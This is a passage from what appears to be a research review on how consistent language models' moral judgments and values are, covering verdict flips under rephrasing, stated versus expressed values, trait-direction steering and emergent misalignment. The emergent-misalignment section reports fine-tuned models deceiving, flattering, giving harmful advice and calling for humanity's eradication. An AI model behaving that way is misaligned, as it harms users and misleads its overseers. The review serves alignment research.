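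The effects of changing the instructions are harder to compare with the others. These tests used a sample with equal numbers of the four main verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts on the full set blamed the other party. Verdicts blaming the other party are the steadiest, so verdicts on the balanced sample would flip more often under any change. The 55% figure also depends on another model sorting free-form advice into categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time. Still, removing the instructions cut the share of answers that put all the blame on the narrator from 38.2% to 9.2%, a drop too large for sorting errors alone to explain. Four reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before answering, were not clearly steadier.

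*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found more stability. Its prompts involve choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolor out of the rain first. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, four models showed no reliable change in how often they put the living being first. However, individual choices could have changed in both directions and canceled out in this overall rate, as they did when Li, Kang and De Bie changed the language of their stories.

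Training a model to be consistent in one respect may not make it consistent in another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on its own moral arguments, whose answers then changed less when the researchers reordered its input. Yet when each side of a conflict told the story, the model agreed with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, almost the same as the 45.3% before training. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced this to 26.8%.

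In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models three versions of each dilemma, translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. They found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons, even when a model had to reason within a single ethical theory, though some combinations of theory and dilemma produced almost none.

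Long answers give this method more chances to find a conflict. If each answer yields n statements, a pair of answers has n² pairs of statements. If each of these conflicts independently with probability c, then

chance of at least one conflict = 1 − (1 − c)^(n²)

With five statements per answer and a c of only 5%, this is 72%. The three versions also raise slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers may be justified.

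### Stated values and actual choices

Researchers have compared models' principles with their choices since at least 2024, when Nunes and colleagues gave models a questionnaire about moral principles and a set of concrete scenarios. Kirgis recounts that they found significant inconsistencies between the two. Yu and colleagues call this gap between abstract principles and concrete judgments "moral hypocrisy." The term suggests insincerity, but the questionnaire and the scenarios also cover different questions. Someone can consider loyalty important in general and still find a joke about an employer only mildly wrong. To interpret the gap, we would need to know how closely people's answers to the questionnaire match their answers to the scenarios.

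Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked at advice. For each of 4,941 situations, GPT-4o stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of the ten Schwartz values. It then advised the user, either at once or after four steps of written reasoning, and other models identified the values in the advice. Three more models took a tenth of the situations. The score is an F1 averaged over the three categories:

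| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Rakshit and colleagues conclude that models often fail to act on the values they state, and that reasoning usually makes this worse. But their score treats any value the advice leaves out as neutral, so brief advice scores badly even if it contradicts none of the stated values. Suppose a model's stated position is "encourage" for six values and "neutral" for four, and its advice encourages three of the six and expresses no others. The F1 is 0.67 for "encourage" and 0.73 for "neutral". The average is 0.47, about what the models scored, if the unused category "discourage" counts as zero, and 0.70 if that category is left out.

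A second measure also fits this explanation. Rakshit and colleagues calculate the distance between stated and expressed values as

(1/20) · (sum of the differences over the ten values)

where a difference is 1 between encouraging and neutral, and 2 between encouraging and discouraging. In the example it is 3/20, or 0.15, and GPT-4o's distance was 0.17 for immediate advice. Most of the gap could therefore come from omission. Counting only the cases where advice discourages a value that the model said it would encourage would separate contradiction from brevity.

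An earlier study, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), found substantial gaps between the values six models stated and the actions they chose. Because the models were choosing actions, brevity in advice cannot explain every such result. The gaps varied with the value, culture and topic. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and found that some models' stated justifications regularly conflicted with their chosen actions. The models also gave nearly the same kind of answer to quite different dilemmas, which is an undesirable form of consistency.

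There is much less evidence about tasks with tools or stakes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, in some cases with a command line and web search, and found that all of them had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks. But these preferences concern kinds of work rather than moral choices. *Human Values Matter* (2026) comes closer to moral conduct by putting models in simulated communities where they can share resources and deceive or betray one another. Giving the agents a value and removing it often changed their behavior in opposite directions, although some values had unexpected effects. Because the researchers set the values themselves, the results show that values can influence conduct, but not that a model's questionnaire answers would predict it.

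### Trait directions as predictors

The persona vectors mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues' directions for character traits, connect hidden states to later behavior more directly. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that they come from comparing a model's hidden states when a prompt tells it to show a trait with those when a prompt tells it to suppress the trait. To see how far further training has moved a model along such a direction v, we can calculate

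shift = (mean hidden state after training − mean hidden state before) · v

Chen and colleagues found that they could use their vectors to predict and control the personality changes that narrow training produces. If training only added a fixed multiple of v to every hidden state, it would be the same as steering.

This method works with one trait at a time. A large shift along a direction for malice predicts malicious answers, and the prediction does not use the angle between malice and any other trait. Researchers could do the same calculation for six moral foundations at once and check whether the six shifts predict six changes in behavior.

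A small test of two traits suggests that the angles between vectors would be only a rough guide to how steering toward one trait affects another. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless". Steering the model toward nervousness increased its carelessness, but only 18% as much as it increased its nervousness. We would expect about 60% if the model's behavior were equally sensitive to both directions, but the sensitivities may differ, as with the moral foundations.

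Results also depend on how a model behaves by default. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), two trait vectors undermined each other only when the model did not naturally show either trait. Traits that it already showed stayed stable in combination. The angles between vectors don't capture these defaults, so two models with the same angles could react differently to the same steering. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that some trait vectors are also partly entangled with refusing requests, since steering a trait also changed scores on safety tests, mostly for the better.

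Hidden states can affect a choice even when the visible text doesn't reveal them. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers a model along a pleasant–unpleasant direction while it writes, then lets it choose what to do next. In the comparison condition, the model rereads the same text without steering before it chooses. Any difference between the choices must come from the stored hidden states. This design could test whether a loyalty direction changes what a model does and not only what it writes, but so far it covers only one dimension, which has no particular moral content.

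### When narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that follows training on a narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original finding by Betley and colleagues that GPT-4o, after training only on insecure code, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

A component shared by all moral directions would help explain this. In the simple model from the first section, a share c of each direction's squared length lies along a common arrow m, and the rest is specific to that foundation. If training moves the hidden states a distance β in the direction opposite to m, the score along every foundation falls by β√c, or about half of β when c is 0.26. If training instead moves them the same distance opposite to the care direction, care falls by β and every other foundation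 by cβ, about a quarter as much. If it moves them only along the part specific to care, no other foundation changes. Training that pushes against the shared component could therefore cause broad misalignment.

Several studies support a common mechanism. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behavior in many domains depends on the same few directions, so damaging them in one domain also damages safe behavior in the others. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in separately trained models and could use a direction from one model to suppress bad behavior in another.

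Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, then ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far the head moved the model toward its own misalignment direction. The same three heads were among the top five in every copy. Restoring the original output of each copy's top five heads reduced the share of misaligned answers:

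| Training material | Before | After restoring five heads | After restoring five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, and all three copies came from the same original model. The researchers also computed every misalignment direction from the medical copy's answers, which could make the copies look more alike. More importantly, each copy has one direction for misalignment in general, so the experiment could not show how care, fairness and loyalty are related.

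Domingues and colleagues provide the best evidence that misalignment has more than one dimension. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on prompts outside the training topic. Each change is a fraction of the room that was left for the behavior to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

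The standard test for emergent misalignment, which consists of eight general questions, tracked the average change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But it left 40.5% of the variation in the separate behaviors unexplained. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the test, the largest difference in any one behavior was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 from sampling noise.

Some of this variation could arise even if all training shifted models along a single axis, because the same shift may produce deception in one model and discrimination in another. Comparing datasets avoids this problem by averaging over the same eight models. Deception was the largest change for only nine of the 13 datasets, so the kind of training also seems to matter. The results fit a large shared component plus parts specific to each behavior. However, Domingues and colleagues did not relate the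 behaviors to hidden states, so we cannot tell whether behaviors with similar directions got worse together.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) comes closest to testing moral foundations. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct material. At each stage, the models took Atari and colleagues' moral questionnaire. Scores ranged from −0.5, the side the original model favored, to 0.5, the opposite side. The trivia models moved from −0.17 to 0.09 after the first training, then to −0.30 after retraining. The change was especially large for care, but answers on equality and purity did not show the reversal. A push along the shared component alone would lower every foundation's score by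 the same amount, but different sensitivities could still make the answers uneven.

The questionnaire did not track conduct in the code models. Their answers moved further toward the original side, from −0.17 to −0.29, while their harmfulness on a separate test rose from about 0.07 to 0.39. Direct questions about what the models would prefer to do tracked conduct better. Across 15 versions of the models, the share of harmful preferences had a strong rank correlation with harmfulness (0.90). Much of that correlation comes from the contrast between the original models and the badly trained ones, and it might be weaker among ordinary models.

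In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded hidden states for evaluation questions before the narrow training and used them to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variance. But they used random directions instead of moral ones, and the hidden states may mainly have reflected each question's topic. Applying the same method to vectors from an unrelated text encoder would show whether the model's own hidden states add any predictive power.

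### Should stable angles lead to reliable conduct?

Nokhiz and colleagues argue that a system that cannot keep to its own commitments cannot be reliably aligned with anyone's values. Yu and colleagues' worry about moral mimicry reflects a similar view, that reliable conduct requires stable structure. If the directions for loyalty and fairness coincided, a model that relied on them could not treat betrayal differently from fraud. If rephrasing a story changed its scores along these directions, the model's verdicts would change too, at least in close cases.

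The opposing view is that conduct depends on how a model weighs concepts in a particular situation. Suppose that a friend asks for a job reference although another candidate is better. With x again for how strongly the model registers a concept and w for the weight it gives it, the model favors the friend when

w_L · x_L > w_F · x_F

Suppose both strengths are 1. One model always uses weights of 2 for loyalty and 1 for fairness, so its verdict is the same whoever describes the case. Another uses those weights when the friend describes the case but reverses them when the employer does, so its verdict changes. The two models can still have identical angles between all their moral directions.

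Reblitz-Richardson interprets the dilemma experiment to mean that understanding a conflict may be separate from deciding it, which would support the same conclusion. The evidence for this interpretation was weak, but if it is right, the directions measured in the experiment describe the model before it has made the choice we want to predict.

Both views can be partly right. Stable directions don't guarantee consistent conduct, because the weight a model gives each one may change. A model can also be consistent without stable directions, since one that always excuses the narrator has a flip rate of zero. We want a model to respond to betrayal and ignore irrelevant wording. To do that, it must represent betrayal reliably in some form, though not necessarily as a direction with fixed angles to those of related concepts.

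An experiment could separate changes in how a model represents a story from changes in how it uses that information. In the usual kind of chat model, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. If the story comes before the instructions, its hidden states are the same whatever the instructions are. Any change in the verdict beyond sampling noise must then come from later processing. Retelling the story does change its hidden states, so researchers could check whether the scores for loyalty and fairness change most in the stories whose verdicts reverse.

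Researchers could also test whether stable angles predict steady verdicts by measuring both in many models. With 14 models, as in Yu and colleagues' study, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level, even if the models were independent. More capable models may have both cleaner directions and steadier verdicts, so the comparison would have to account for general ability. Within a single model, moral directions would have to improve on a simpler predictor, which is how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about the same post 15 times, this variety correlated at 0.23 to 0.49 with how often the model's verdict flipped when they changed the post.
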